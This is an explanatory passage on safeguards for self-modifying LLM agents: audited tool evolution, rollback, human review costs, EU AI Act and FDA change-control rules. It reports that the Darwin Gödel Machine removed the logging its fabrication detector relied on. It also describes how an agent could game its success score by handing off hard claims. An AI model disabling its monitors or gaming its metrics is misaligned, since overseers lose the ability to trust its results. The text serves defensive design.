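Code that an agent writes needs an independent check before the agent can reuse it, even when the code is meant to improve safety. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that writes its own safety tools. With the two models they examined, an average of more than 20 per cent of new tools contained security weaknesses. With one of the models, a separate auditing agent reduced the share among programming tools from 44.8 to 8.2 per cent. A language model judged which tools were weak, so the exact rates are uncertain.

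If an accepted update turns out badly, the shop can *roll back* to an earlier version. Steward saves each quarter's changes as one entry in Git, a common version-control program, so one command reverses them all. But an update's consequences can remain after its text is rolled back. Deleting insight 112 wouldn't remove insight 131, which was derived from it, or recover any refunds. The shop has to use the log to find such later insights and test them as well.

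Mao and colleagues tested a gentler option in a system called SafeEvolve. A model looks for unsafe steps in each new skill and deletes or narrows them. A later version first checks that the repaired skill still works on harmless tasks. If it doesn't, the system quarantines the original skill and can later restore it or remove it for good. The basic version reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent.

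All of these protections fail if the agent can edit its own acceptance test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, keeps a change only if the new version does well on a benchmark. According to So and colleagues, it removed the logging that its own detector of made-up results relied on. Without the logs, such a detector can stop raising alarms while the agent still makes things up. The shop should therefore keep the test, its cases, the logs and the rollback program where the agent has no write permission.

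The agent may still be able to influence its score by changing which claims are counted. If the test counts only claims that the agent settles by itself, an insight such as "Pass difficult claims to staff" will raise the success rate without improving any of the agent's decisions. The test has to count every claim, including those that staff finished.

A test result also becomes less reliable over time. Ding and colleagues describe *audit debt*, which builds up when a system tests an update only once, before accepting it, and then keeps reusing it under different conditions. An insight about parcel damage could pass in March and be wrong by June because the shop has changed couriers. The shop can limit this debt by giving each insight an expiry date and retesting it before renewal, starting with insights that affect payments.

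### How much time human review takes

A person could approve every update before it takes effect. Suppose the shop's agent writes 50 insights a day. A reviewer needs 3 minutes to read each one and look for similar insights in the store, and 7 minutes to check it against the chat it came from. One insight in ten affects payments and needs another 40 minutes for reruns. The total time for $N$ updates is

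$$T = N\,(3 + 7 + 0.1 \times 40) = 14N \text{ minutes}$$

If a reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, this gives:

| Updates | Reviewing time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a day | 1.2 hours a day | 1, part-time |
| 50 a day | 11.7 hours a day | 2 |
| 500 a day | 117 hours a day | 20 |
| 3 a quarter, Steward's limit | 42 minutes a quarter | 1, occasionally |

The shop could manage with one reviewer by fully checking the five insights that affect payments and reading a random tenth of the other 45. That takes about five hours a day but leaves about 40 insights unread, so a harmful one among the 45 would have a 90 per cent chance of going unread. It is also hard to tell which insights affect payments. For example, "Trust customers who have been with us for years" doesn't mention payments but could affect many refunds.

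Letting the agent write fewer insights would be safer. The shop could collect the agent's suggestions for a week and accept only the most useful ones, which would also give it time to test them together. Reviewers can't see how insights interact by reading them one at a time, and a store of 1,000 contains almost 500,000 possible pairs. Slower learning means the agent will repeat some mistakes while it waits for approval, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that can pay out money.

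### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification*, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, a change isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, as could happen with a hiring agent that learns from its own past selections.

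Nobody can list in advance the sentences an agent will write for itself. A provider could more plausibly describe which parts of the agent may change, which tests every update must pass and how much its performance may vary. It is uncertain whether this description would be specific enough for Article 43.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the agency to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker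 of software that looks for strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it missed no more strokes than the old one.

The guidance allows automatic updates, but it calls for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. An agent that writes whatever insights it finds useful would have difficulty meeting this standard. Steward's gate wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't require an insight to improve results before the system applies it.
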